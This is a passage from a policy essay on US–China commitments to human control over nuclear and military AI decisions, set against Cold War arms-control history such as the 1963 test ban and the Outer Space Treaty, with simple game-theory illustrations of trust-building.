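Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns of this situation. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, expects leaders under stress to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment, a habit known as automation bias. He also fears that menus of options written by algorithms will leave out creative solutions. The Cuban missile crisis lends some support to this second concern. Almost all of Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes on the missile sites, but he had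 days to decide and chose a blockade and secret diplomacy instead. A menu based on the majority view in the first hours might not have included the blockade.

An opposing essay in AI Frontiers argues that no leader would blindly follow a machine on the most important decision of his life. That is probably true of a leader who has time to think. But the essay also cites evidence that leaders in a hurry tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and in a six-minute crisis those ideas might come from the software.

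The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not earlier steps such as raising alert levels. In November 1983 the Soviet Union suspected that a NATO exercise called Able Archer was cover for an attack, and it put real warheads on some of its forces. Leonard Perroots, an American general, advised his superiors not to respond in kind. If an AI system had been allowed to raise the American alert level automatically, the Lima statement would not have prevented it from doing so. Each side might then have taken the other's alert as a sign that an attack was coming.

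### A system set in advance to retaliate

In the 1980s Soviet engineers built a system called Perimeter so the country could strike back even if an attack killed its leaders. If sensors registered nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the links to the high command failed, it could send launch orders to the surviving missiles. By most accounts it left the last step to a small crew in a deep bunker.

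A version of Perimeter with no crew is the clearest case of something the Lima statement forbids. The decision to use nuclear weapons has to mean the choice to fire them in a particular situation, and without a crew nobody would make that choice. Building the machine and switching it on can't count as human control, because people do that with every machine and the rule would then exclude nothing. The statement allows the system with a crew, even if the crew is two junior officers who have lost contact with everyone else.

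A system that would fire unless somebody stopped it is harder to classify. On the reading given here it is forbidden, because nobody has chosen to fire. But a government could claim that the power to cancel is a form of control, and China's past statements on other weapons make that claim more plausible. China has tended to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can switch it off once it is running. Under that definition, China could support a ban on autonomous weapons and still keep almost every system an army might want. If Chinese officials understood "human control" in the same way, a launch system with an off switch might satisfy them.

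### AI-guided conventional weapons near nuclear forces

Swarms of drones or missiles with ordinary explosives could destroy a nuclear power's radars, command posts or launchers. The country under attack might conclude that its rival was trying to disarm it and use its remaining nuclear weapons before it lost them. Kimball says India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure in this way during its 2025 war with Pakistan.

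The Lima statement permits conventional strikes on nuclear forces, even when software picks the targets, because it covers only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Brookings would extend the ban on AI control to these strikes, and gives as its example the air strikes Kennedy turned down in 1962. Both governments would then have to limit a technology they are spending heavily to acquire, because their armies want AI to find and hit targets quickly. They would also have to agree on which targets counted, which could be difficult because some Chinese and American systems may serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

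The Lima statement rules out an AI that decides on its own to launch nuclear weapons. It does not bar AI from shaping a leader's understanding of events or from starting fighting that might lead to a nuclear exchange. It also does not settle how much judgment counts as control when a president has only minutes to assess an AI's advice.

### Whether it changed anything

Neither country gave up a known plan. The United States already had its October framework, which allowed agencies no waivers, and had made a similar commitment with Britain and France years before. Congress added its own human-in-the-loop provision to the defence act for fiscal year 2025. In China, according to AI Frontiers, only Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can authorise a launch. The essay also cites a review of more than 9,000 Chinese military procurement requests related to AI, none of which concerned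 nuclear decisions. Secret programmes might not appear in such requests, but the finding fits what is known about a leadership that likes to keep military decisions in Beijing.

Asked in Lima how urgent the danger was, Sullivan said he was not suggesting that anyone had been about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He called the sentence on human control a place to start and classed it as "nuclear risk reduction", meaning practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control, which deals with the number and location of weapons.

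It would also be very hard to find out whether either side broke the rule. The relevant software is inside some of the most secret systems a government has. From outside, a launch system that waits for a human order looks the same as one that does not, until it fires. Even an inspector with full access would learn only what the software did at the time of the inspection, since a programmer could change it afterwards. Sullivan makes a similar point about AI in general, contrasting counting missiles, which have detectable signatures, with counting algorithms.

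The lack of verification matters less here than it would for most agreements. Under the rule for accepting a ban, a state should worry about undetected cheating when its rival has much to gain from it. An automatic retaliation system deters an enemy only if the enemy knows it exists, so a state that built one in secret would lose much of the benefit. The greater danger to the other side is an accident. A Chinese system that misfired could kill millions of Americans even if it had never given China an advantage. But China would also risk its own destruction, which gives it a stronger reason to prevent such an accident than the Lima statement does.

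Critics have therefore questioned the statement's value. A year before Lima, Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" that nobody wants AI to control nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers argues that Biden and Xi agreed so easily because AI control of nuclear weapons was "something they would never have considered anyway."

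Sullivan replies that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit", and that the statement proved the two AI powers could manage a risk together while competing hard. He is right that the agreement was hard to get. But the critics are talking about what the two governments gave up, and a long negotiation does not show that they gave up anything. Chinese officials may have spent a year worrying about Russia's reaction, or about appearing to follow an American lead, without ever wanting to automate their launch decisions.

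Still, AI Frontiers is too confident that governments will never want automated launch. The Soviet Union came close to it with much cruder technology because it feared losing its leaders in a first strike, and shorter warning times could revive that fear. States afraid of falling behind a competitor might also rush unproven AI into their command systems, according to the study of the five nuclear powers. An American official could then justify automation by pointing to Chinese automation, as officials now do with frontier development. Opponents in both capitals could cite the Lima statement against such a plan.

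The commitment has also outlasted the Biden administration, which negotiated it. Sullivan admitted in Lima that he had no assurance from the incoming Trump administration. Eleven months later, American diplomats joined Britain and France in restating their commitment to human control over nuclear use, though while explaining a vote against a UN resolution on the subject.

### The vote at the United Nations

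Mexico proposed the resolution, and the General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine states against. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. None of the nine countries that have nuclear weapons voted in favour.

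The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, goes further than the Lima statement. In it, members demand human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications, including systems that contain AI. They also urge nuclear states to publish doctrines under which no AI system may "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to tell international forums, as far as national security allows, how they are putting this into practice. Although it uses the word "demands", the resolution is not legally binding.

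The only objection in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three Western nuclear powers, is that this resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. In the same passage, the three restated their commitment to human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That is about as broad as what the resolution demands, so they are very unlikely to have objected to the principle. They may have disliked the invitation to publish their arrangements and discuss them with countries that have no nuclear weapons.

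The Trump administration was also turning against UN involvement in AI more generally. The United States supported a broader resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against its successor in 2025 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). American diplomats complained that the 2025 resolution could lead towards "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology.

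China's abstention has several possible explanations. It had affirmed the principle with Washington a year earlier, and the resolution's preamble cited that affirmation with approval, so a vote against would have been awkward. A vote in favour would have committed it politically to publishing its policy on a subject it keeps very secret. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, also observed in 2023 that Beijing seemed reluctant to give the General Assembly a larger role in regulating military AI, and preferred a forum in Geneva where decisions need consensus.

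Some governments in the debate noticed the same gap that appears in the hard cases. Switzerland voted for the resolution but regretted that it did not address how to ensure human control over nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt, which also voted in favour, complained that the nuclear powers had still not supported the text after Mexico softened it to win them over.

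The two rivals affirmed the Lima statement, a sentence with no definitions or reporting requirements. But when other countries asked them to explain how they applied it, one voted no and the other abstained.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Two years after Lima, Trump and Xi reportedly extended the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to war in general. The two governments have published no joint text.

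The content of the understanding therefore depends on Bessent's wording in his television interview, which varied. According to AsiaOne, he first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's term for AI. He then said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions." Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

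The broadest of the three rules would require a person to take part whenever an AI system decided anything of military importance, down to which truck a drone should hit. The narrowest would require a person to take part only in launching a major operation, after which software could choose every target. In the first four weeks of the war with Iran in 2026, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets with the help of AI, by AI Frontiers' count. People had ordered the campaign, so the narrowest rule would have allowed every strike, even if no one had approved it individually.

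"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". That spring, a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Analysts and officers were involved throughout, but they caught the error only after the military had begun preparing the operation.

If the broadest version is correct, the understanding would be more demanding than anything in the Lima statement, because conventional forces have strong reasons to let machines act faster than people can. Wang told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the two countries' interests aligned on nuclear weapons but that with conventional ones "it gets a little murkier." Washington's conduct elsewhere suggests that it did not intend to accept much of a limit. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended the same week as the Shenzhen meeting with an agreement to hold more talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*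 (2026) reported that opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers had watered down the result and left open whether any future rules would be legally binding. The United States would have had less reason to resist written rules if it had just accepted a serious restriction on autonomous warfare.

Bessent presented the understanding as one of the main achievements of the trip, and he may have been summarising a more careful agreement that officials have yet to release. Until they do, his description is only one side's account of a conversation, and an American commander could not tell from it which actions are now forbidden.

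### Lima, Shenzhen and the test ban

The 1963 test ban was also a limited promise about conduct, and it left out underground testing, the part the superpowers most wanted to keep. It was still much more substantial than either of the later agreements.

| | 1963 test ban | Lima statement (2024) | Shenzhen understanding (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Ratified treaty, with three months' notice to leave | One sentence in each government's summary | An American official's spoken account; no joint text |
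| Activity given up | Tests in the air, in space and under water, which both superpowers had carried out | Letting a machine decide on nuclear use, which neither side was known to plan | Depends on which of Bessent's versions is right |
| Means of checking | Air sampling, satellites and other national technical means | None | None |
| Cost | Some military knowledge, and the price of the safeguards | Almost nothing at present | Almost nothing on the narrowest version |

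Because the test ban was a treaty, Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve it. He had to win over the Joint Chiefs and answer hostile questions in public for weeks, and the senators knew exactly which tests the country was giving up. The Lima statement needed no Senate vote, so Biden did not have to persuade anyone, and no general had to testify about what it ruled out. A treaty fight might have forced the administration to say whether a president with six minutes to choose from a ranked list of strikes was in control of the decision.

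In 1963 the superpowers gave up a kind of nuclear testing that they had carried out hundreds of times and that some of their own officers wanted to continue. The Joint Chiefs could list the experiments they would lose. No comparable list exists for the Lima statement, and nobody in either country is known to have asked for compensation. The test ban is therefore better evidence than Lima that a rival will accept a limit on something it values, even though both superpowers could still test underground.

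The main weakness of the later agreements as models for AI is that compliance is hard to check. The test ban worked without trust because an explosion in the air scatters evidence beyond the tester's borders, whereas a decision made by software leaves no such trace. Washington and Beijing will probably both keep to the Lima statement because neither wants to break it, so they will learn nothing from this about how to verify a promise that one of them does want to break.

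The Lima statement required little of either country, which is partly an advantage. In 1967 the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, which neither had done, and it was easier to agree before either had an orbital force to protect. A promise about launch decisions may be worth making early for the same reason, since faster missiles and better AI will probably make automation more tempting. But the 1967 promise was in a treaty with a defined subject. If a Chinese or American general proposes a system that fires unless somebody stops it, arguing that there is no longer time to wait for a human decision, the Lima statement does not clearly forbid building it, and the other country may never find out that it exists.

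## Whether narrow agreements lead to wider ones

Supporters of a modest agreement often defend it as a first step. Kennedy hoped that more would follow the hotline, and Sullivan called the Lima statement a place to start. This defence matters most for agreements that require little of either side, which may have little value of their own but still be worth having if they lead to better ones.

A first step here means an agreement that makes a later, wider one more likely. Coming earlier isn't enough. In December 1959 the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which banned military activity and nuclear explosions on the continent and allowed inspections. The superpowers signed the test ban less than four years later, but the Berlin crisis, the return to nuclear testing and the Cuban crisis came in between. The order of the two treaties is no evidence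 that one led to the other.

A wider agreement can follow a narrow one without being caused by it, as an invented example shows. Suppose relations between two rivals are good half the time and bad half the time. They sign a narrow agreement in 80 per cent of the good periods and 20 per cent of the bad ones. Whether or not they sign one, they later reach a wider agreement in 60 per cent of the good periods and 10 per cent of the bad ones. A wider agreement would then follow in half the periods with a narrow agreement and a fifth of those without one. A historian who looked only at the agreements might conclude that the narrow one more than doubled the chance of a wider one, when it had no effect and good relations made both more likely.

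### Osgood's small steps and the Kennedy "experiment"

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, thought rivals could use the habits of the arms race to slow it down. In October 1961 he told Tocsin, a disarmament group at Harvard, that the great powers were already geared to respond to each other's moves, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). If they answered each new weapon with another, they might also answer a conciliatory step with one of their own.

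Osgood developed the idea in a 1962 book and called it graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a policy of reducing tension and then takes a step large enough to notice but too small to endanger its security. It invites the other side to do something in return without saying what, because a suspicious rival would probably find any specific demand excessive. If the rival responds, the next step can be somewhat larger. If it doesn't, the first side keeps taking small steps for a considerable time, until the change of policy is hard to deny. The first side answers hostile moves firmly, but not so harshly that it closes off further progress. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a magazine in Portland, Oregon, quotes Osgood's rules and his remark that the process is "more like courtship than marriage".

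The sociologist Amitai Etzioni's article "The Kennedy Experiment" treated the events of 1963 as a test of this idea. The sequence appears to support it. Kennedy gave his speech on 10 June, and five days later Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers. The hotline agreement came on 20 June and the test ban in August. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy scholar at Harvard, accepts this reading. He notes in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (2023) that the Soviets also stopped jamming Voice of America so that their citizens could hear the speech, and printed the full text in their newspapers.

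Some of this sequence had other causes. The Soviet Union had accepted the idea of a hotline on 5 April, two months before Kennedy's speech, so the agreement was not a response to it. Kennedy gave up little by promising not to test in the atmosphere, because the United States would not have been ready to test there for about a year. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, the treaty resulted from the shock of the Cuban crisis and Khrushchev's desperate need to cut military costs and raise living standards.

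It is also unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), also by Bunn, says that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said he had not heard of GRIT until the 1980s and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Osgood's method might work even for a president who had never read him. But without a plan for further steps, Kennedy was not testing the most distinctive part of the theory, which is to keep going when the rival doesn't respond.

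Etzioni thought the process stalled in the autumn of 1963 because it was working too well. Khrushchev began to offer initiatives of his own, and Washington had to match them or let relations worsen. West Germany was objecting more and more bitterly, and an election year was approaching. If Etzioni is right, American reluctance was the main obstacle to a wider agreement at that point. In the adversary argument, failure is the rival's fault, which leaves out this reluctance.

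Bunn thinks Etzioni stopped watching too soon. Over the following months both governments announced cuts in military spending, small troop withdrawals from the front lines in Central Europe and, in 1964, cuts in production of the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. They consulted informally before each announcement but did not negotiate detailed terms or arrange any verification. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example".

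The fissile cuts are the best evidence for Osgood's theory in this period, because the two sides matched each other without a treaty. They are weaker evidence of sacrifice, because the United States would probably have made much the same cut without any Soviet response. In January 1964, before the parallel announcements, President Johnson told Congress that he was cutting production of enriched uranium by a quarter because the country should not stockpile arms beyond its needs. The exchange also did not lead to a treaty, as the Soviets refused American proposals for a verified end to production for the rest of the decade.

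The closest later parallel is from 1991, when President George H. W. Bush withdrew most American short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and took bombers off alert. Moscow responded with similar cuts. Bunn calls these the fastest nuclear reductions ever. But they came as the Soviet Union was falling apart, when both governments had an urgent reason to gather up weapons scattered across several republics.

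### Kydd's test of a trustworthy rival

Osgood wanted the early steps to be safe. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that a step can be too safe to be useful, because a state can reassure its rival only by taking a risk that an untrustworthy state would be less willing to take.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain his model as a game with two rounds. Each player is either benign or hostile and knows only its own type. In each round both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and the first round is for smaller stakes than the second. In the version that Yoder and Haynes use, the second-round payoffs are:

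- If both cooperate, a benign player gets 2 and a hostile player gets 1.
- If a player defects while its rival cooperates, a benign player gets 1 and a hostile player gets 2.
- If both defect, each gets 0.
- If a player cooperates while its rival defects, it gets −1, whatever its type.

A hostile player therefore prefers to exploit a cooperative rival, and a benign player prefers to cooperate with it. Suppose each player thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other is benign. Each expects benign players to cooperate in the first round and hostile ones to defect, so a benign rival will trust a player in the second round if it cooperated in the first. The table shows each type's expected gain over the whole game. Its first column gives the first-round stakes as a fraction of the second-round stakes.

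| First-round stakes | Benign player cooperates first | Benign player defects first | Hostile player cooperates first | Hostile player defects first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.32 |

When the stakes are 0.1, benign and hostile players both do better by cooperating. A hostile player will pass up a small gain so that its rival trusts it when more is at stake. Its cooperation therefore doesn't show whether it is hostile. When the stakes are 0.8, even a benign player finds cooperation too dangerous. At 0.5, a benign player cooperates and a hostile one defects, so each can learn the other's type.

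Kydd concludes that suitable stakes exist however little the players trust each other, but the range can be very small. If the chance *t* that the other player is benign is below one half, then for these payoffs the first round has to be worth between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) times as much as the second. With *t* at 0.2, that range is 0.40 to 0.67. With *t* at 0.05, it is 0.10 to 0.11. Two governments that deeply distrust each other would have to choose the size of their first agreement more precisely than diplomacy allows.

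Yoder and Haynes had volunteers play the game in a laboratory. As Kydd predicted, benign players were best at recognising each other when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But the effect was much smaller than in theory, and pairs of benign players often ended up competing anyway. Low initial trust also made cooperation harder, although in theory it should not have mattered as long as the stakes were right. Governments, unlike the volunteers, have intelligence services and years to watch each other. Still, the result suggests that a well-chosen first step improves the odds of cooperation without making it likely.

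Narrow agreements are limited because a wary state learns least about its rival when both give up the activities that are safest to give up. The test ban was somewhat more informative than the hotline or the Lima statement, because both superpowers gave up experiments that their military officers wanted. But Khrushchev thought the Soviet Union had already tested enough, so even a hostile Soviet government might have signed.

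### Staff and routine

A narrow agreement can also leave in place people who know how to make the next one, even if the two sides trust each other no more than before. The United States created an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under Kennedy in 1961. The same year, the two superpowers agreed to set up the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which became their main forum. In its history of the Johnson years, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025) describes the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as the principal achievement in its field and says the agency took the leading role in the long negotiations. The agency had reason to emphasise its own role, but it did have staff and a research programme that lasted through a change of president.

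Both bodies existed before the test ban, which at most gave them a success to build on. This makes it harder to credit the treaty with what the same officials achieved later, because they might have done it anyway.

### Weapons in orbit

The agreements on space contain the clearest example of a first step. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the radiation damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit. Kennedy had set up a secret committee to consider, among other things, a ban on nuclear weapons in space. It unanimously advised against one. Its members feared that foreign inspectors would learn about American spy satellites, and the United States had no way to detect a nuclear weapon in orbit.

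According to *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025), Kennedy overruled them. In a memo that July, he questioned whether the United States had to insist on inspection "on all subjects". In September 1963, a month after the test ban was signed, the Soviet diplomat Igor Usachev privately told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that Moscow had been "very wary" of demands for inspection. Garthoff told him that the Americans would not demand it, and Gromyko soon publicly proposed a joint declaration. In October, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution against placing nuclear weapons in orbit. Diplomats later put its wording into Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

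Unlike the resolution, the treaty was legally binding, as The Space Review explains. The resolution almost certainly made the treaty easier to conclude, because negotiators in 1967 used a text that both superpowers had already accepted instead of having to write one.

The test ban's contribution is less certain. Kennedy gave up on inspecting satellites a year before he signed it, and both agreements came from the same willingness to rely on national technical means. A month after signing the treaty, which had no inspections, the Soviets still needed Garthoff's assurance about inspection, so the treaty had not settled the question for them. The test ban may have made Garthoff's conversation with Usachev easier, but there is no evidence that it was necessary.

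Space was also an easy subject. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, the Outer Space Treaty closed off "unattractive avenues for military competition", while conventional weapons in orbit and nuclear missiles passing through space remained legal. The treaty turned the 1963 promise not to put nuclear weapons in orbit into law and also banned military use of the Moon and other celestial bodies, but it did not limit the missiles that the superpowers were competing to build. Nor did it provide for inspecting objects in orbit. The United States had planned to inspect satellites at close range with non-nuclear interceptors, which might have carried detectors for nuclear material, but the cost of the Vietnam War helped to end the project before it flew. In 2024 Sullivan said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against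 satellites. President Putin denied it, and the treaty provides no way to settle the dispute.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016) says that the 1963 treaty began a new era of cooperation, and gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example. St. Louis Public Radio (2013) also says the test ban helped pave the way for that treaty. The preamble of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recalls the promise made in 1963 to seek an end to all nuclear tests. A country that had renounced atmospheric tests would also find it harder to build a bomb, so the two treaties worked towards the same goal.

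Since the 1950s the superpowers had wanted to stop other countries from acquiring the bomb, and China's first test in October 1964 made the problem more urgent. The agency's history dates the breakthrough in negotiations to the year from September 1966, three years after the test ban. By then Kennedy was dead, Khrushchev had lost power and American troops were fighting in Vietnam. If the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had depended on the trust that Kennedy and Khrushchev built up, it would probably have failed once they were gone. But both governments still wanted to keep the bomb from other countries, and the officials in Geneva were still in place.

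Wenger and Suri (2000) give a broader version of this explanation in *The Nuclear Revolution, Social Dissent, and the Evolution of Détente*. They argue that the superpowers moved closer in 1963 because the two had begun to think more about their own interests than those of their allies. They call this period the "little détente", from the French word for an easing of tension, and see 1964 to 1968 as years of stagnation. They agree that the nuclear stalemate helped improve relations, but they see a less direct link than many earlier historians did, and emphasise that the stalemate also made allies doubt whether the superpowers would defend them.

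The test ban made some wider cooperation harder. France and China both saw it as a bargain between the established nuclear powers at their expense. In 1964 they established diplomatic relations, partly because they both opposed such deals. Neither joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. An agreement can bring two rivals closer while pushing away other countries that a wider agreement may need.

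### The strategic arms limits of 1972

In 1972 the superpowers agreed for the first time to cap weapons central to their competition, limiting missile defences and freezing the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Bunn says the change of atmosphere in 1963 also opened the way to the talks that led to these limits.

The change in the balance of forces is a better explanation. In January 1964, months after the test ban, Johnson proposed a verified freeze on missiles and bombers. The United States was far ahead, and the Soviet Union refused. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente* describes how the Americans then cut their planned missile programme and decided to accept parity, while the Soviets built until they had about as many strategic missiles. Once they had caught up, a freeze would no longer keep them behind. The test ban was already in force in 1964, so if it had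 been enough to make a freeze acceptable, the Soviets could have accepted one then.

Reconnaissance satellites removed another obstacle, because each side could photograph and count the other's missile silos from orbit without either having to admit inspectors. President Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972, three months before he signed the agreements in Moscow, and the Soviets had reason to keep the United States and China from becoming too friendly. The Vietnam War damaged US–Soviet relations in the 1960s but later gave Nixon a reason to seek Soviet help in ending it.

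The test ban and the hotline still contributed something to later arms control. The ban had shown that a treaty could rely on national technical means and survive, and American officials could point to that experience in 1972. The wider talks on strategic arms also strengthened the hotline by producing the 1971 agreements that improved it and specified when to use it.

### The long road to a full test ban

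The parties to the 1963 partial test ban promised to keep working towards a ban on all tests, so progress on that ban is the most direct evidence of whether the treaty led to a wider one. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they did not bring that agreement into force until 1990, after they had agreed on better ways to measure explosions. Negotiators completed a treaty banning all tests in 1996. It is still not in force, and the United States is among several countries that have yet to ratify it.

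The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that the 1963 treaty laid the groundwork for the full ban. It also credits scientists, who kept improving the instruments for detecting underground explosions. From 1976 an international Group of Scientific Experts worked on how to monitor a full ban, and its research was available when the politics changed. This looks like a good example of staff and routine helping to bring about a wider agreement. But the experts were solving the problem that had kept negotiators from reaching a full ban before 1963, and it would have needed solving even without the partial ban.

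The end of the Cold War was probably the most important cause. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992. As late as 1991, the United States was blocking the attempt to turn the 1963 treaty into a full ban. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, underground testing went on for three decades after the partial ban. A partial agreement can also delay a fuller one by removing the complaint that led the public to support it, and the main complaint about testing had been fallout.

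### The lapse and return of US–China AI talks

The US–China record is much shorter. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and affirmed the Lima statement that November. The Geneva talks lapsed when Trump took office. The next substantial move came at the Beijing summit in May 2026, and the two presidents set up the AI Dialogue that September.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the lapse mainly to who ran the talks. A White House official and an acting State Department envoy led the American team, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team. Neither team came from an institution that could both test advanced models and make decisions about them. The envoy's position ended with the change of administration, so nobody was responsible for continuing the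 talks.

That explanation is plausible, and it shows how much the superpowers gained from having a permanent arms control agency. But a new president may also end his predecessor's talks because he doesn't want them, however good the staff. The Asia Society accepts that distrust and competition remain fundamental. American institutions for testing AI are still fragile. In April 2026 the White House removed the new head of the government's main centre for evaluating AI models four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic.

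The 2026 talks grew out of trade negotiations led by Bessent, whose Treasury Department had not been a major player in AI policy, and did not simply continue the Geneva talks. Beijing announced them as a formal result of the May summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* traces the new interest partly to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software weaknesses. Lizzi Lee, one of the contributors, says that Chinese officials first suspected American hype, then began to worry that American firms would keep such models to themselves while Chinese networks remained exposed.

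So the Lima statement does not seem to have led to the talks. A different department ran them in response to a new danger, and they were not mainly about nuclear weapons. If Biden and Xi had never affirmed the statement, Mythos would still have alarmed both governments, and Bessent would still have been negotiating with Beijing about trade.

Lima more plausibly contributed to the Shenzhen understanding, because that understanding applies a similar principle to ordinary military operations. Chinese officials had already accepted human control over nuclear use, so they may have found it easier to accept human involvement elsewhere. But the evidence is thin. Bessent's accounts of Shenzhen don't repeat the wording of the Lima statement, whereas the drafters of the Outer Space Treaty reused the wording of the 1963 resolution. Trump also had little reason to present his own achievement as an extension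 of Biden's.

*The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026) argues that the Lima statement can either remain a one-off or lead to something larger, depending on what the two governments do next. That is right, and it means the statement does not yet count as a first step. It would become one only if officials used it to reach a later agreement, for example by borrowing its wording for a text on military AI or by asking the people who negotiated it to help.

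### What would count as evidence

Several kinds of evidence can show whether a narrow agreement led to a wider one or merely came before it. Shared wording, as with weapons in orbit, is good evidence because it shows that the negotiators used the earlier text. Records of private discussions could show that officials changed their view of a rival after it kept an agreement. If a government refuses a proposal both before and after a narrow agreement and accepts it only after something else changes, as the Soviets did with a missile freeze, the other change is probably the more important cause.

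A list of treaties after 1963 leaves out the narrow agreements that led to nothing wider, so it makes first steps look more reliable than they are. The crisis links that Washington and Beijing set up in 1998 and 2008, for example, have not led to a limit on any major weapon. To judge whether narrow agreements help, historians would also need to look for wide agreements that rivals reached without a narrow one first.

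A few cases can settle little about whether narrow agreements lead to wider ones. Suppose someone thinks narrow agreements are as likely to help as not. She expects a wider agreement to follow within ten years in 60 per cent of rivalries if they help, and in 40 per cent if they don't. The American and Soviet success after 1963 should raise her belief that narrow agreements help from 50 to 60 per cent. The lack of a wider agreement after the American and Chinese crisis links should bring it back to 50. The seven measures from 1963 to 1996 do not count as seven separate successes, because the same two countries made or led all of them and the same causes influenced several.

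These cases can still rule out the claims that narrow agreements always lead to further ones or never do. The space resolution helped produce a firmer agreement, while the US–China crisis links have existed for decades without doing so. The AI Dialogue will face a useful test when Trump leaves office in January 2029. If the next administration continues the talks with some of the same officials, the Dialogue will have survived the kind of change that ended the Geneva channel.

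## Whether narrow agreements take the pressure off while the race goes on

A narrow agreement may also make a wider one less likely. It can remove the harm that people notice, or satisfy officials who might otherwise have backed something stronger. Critics of the 1963 test ban have long described it as a substitute for a wider agreement.

Their argument starts from the claim that governments accept deep limits on their weapons only under pressure. In the 1950s and early 1960s, they say, much of that pressure came from fear of fallout. The treaty relieved that fear, and no equally strong concern replaced it. On this account, if the superpowers had kept testing in the air, people would have kept protesting until they got a full ban. A person can accept the rest of the argument and reject this last claim, which is also the hardest to check because we can't observe what would have happened without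 the treaty.

### Tests, warheads and fallout

Testing moved underground almost completely after 1963. The table compares the number of tests before and after, and its yearly totals match those in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

| Tests a year | US, above ground or under water | US, underground | Soviet, above ground or under water | Soviet, underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
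| 1958–62 (average) | 20 | 16 | 34 | Under 1 |
| 1962 | 39 | 57 | 78 | 1 |
| 1964 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 9 |
| 1964–68 (average) | 0 | 46 | 0 | 15 |

American testing rose by a quarter between the two five-year periods, but the earlier period included 1959 and 1960, when neither superpower tested. In the other three years of that period, the United States averaged 61 tests a year, more than in the later period. Soviet testing fell by more than half. In *The Politics of Achieving Meaningful Arms Control* (1977), Scoville, a former CIA and arms control official, complained that both countries had tested faster underground than they did before the agreement. He was wrong about the Soviets in those first years, although they later sped up and averaged about 18 tests a year from 1964 to 1990.

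The number of warheads also kept growing. The American stockpile rose from 28,133 in 1963 to a peak of 31,255 in 1967, according to the NNSA, the US agency that maintains it. The Soviet stockpile grew about tenfold, from 4,238 in 1963 to 45,000 in 1986, according to estimates in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table reproduced by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) puts the Soviet peak lower, at just over 40,700. In *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, Kristensen and Norris (2013) estimate that the world total passed 70,000 in the mid-1980s, about twice what it had been when the treaty was signed.

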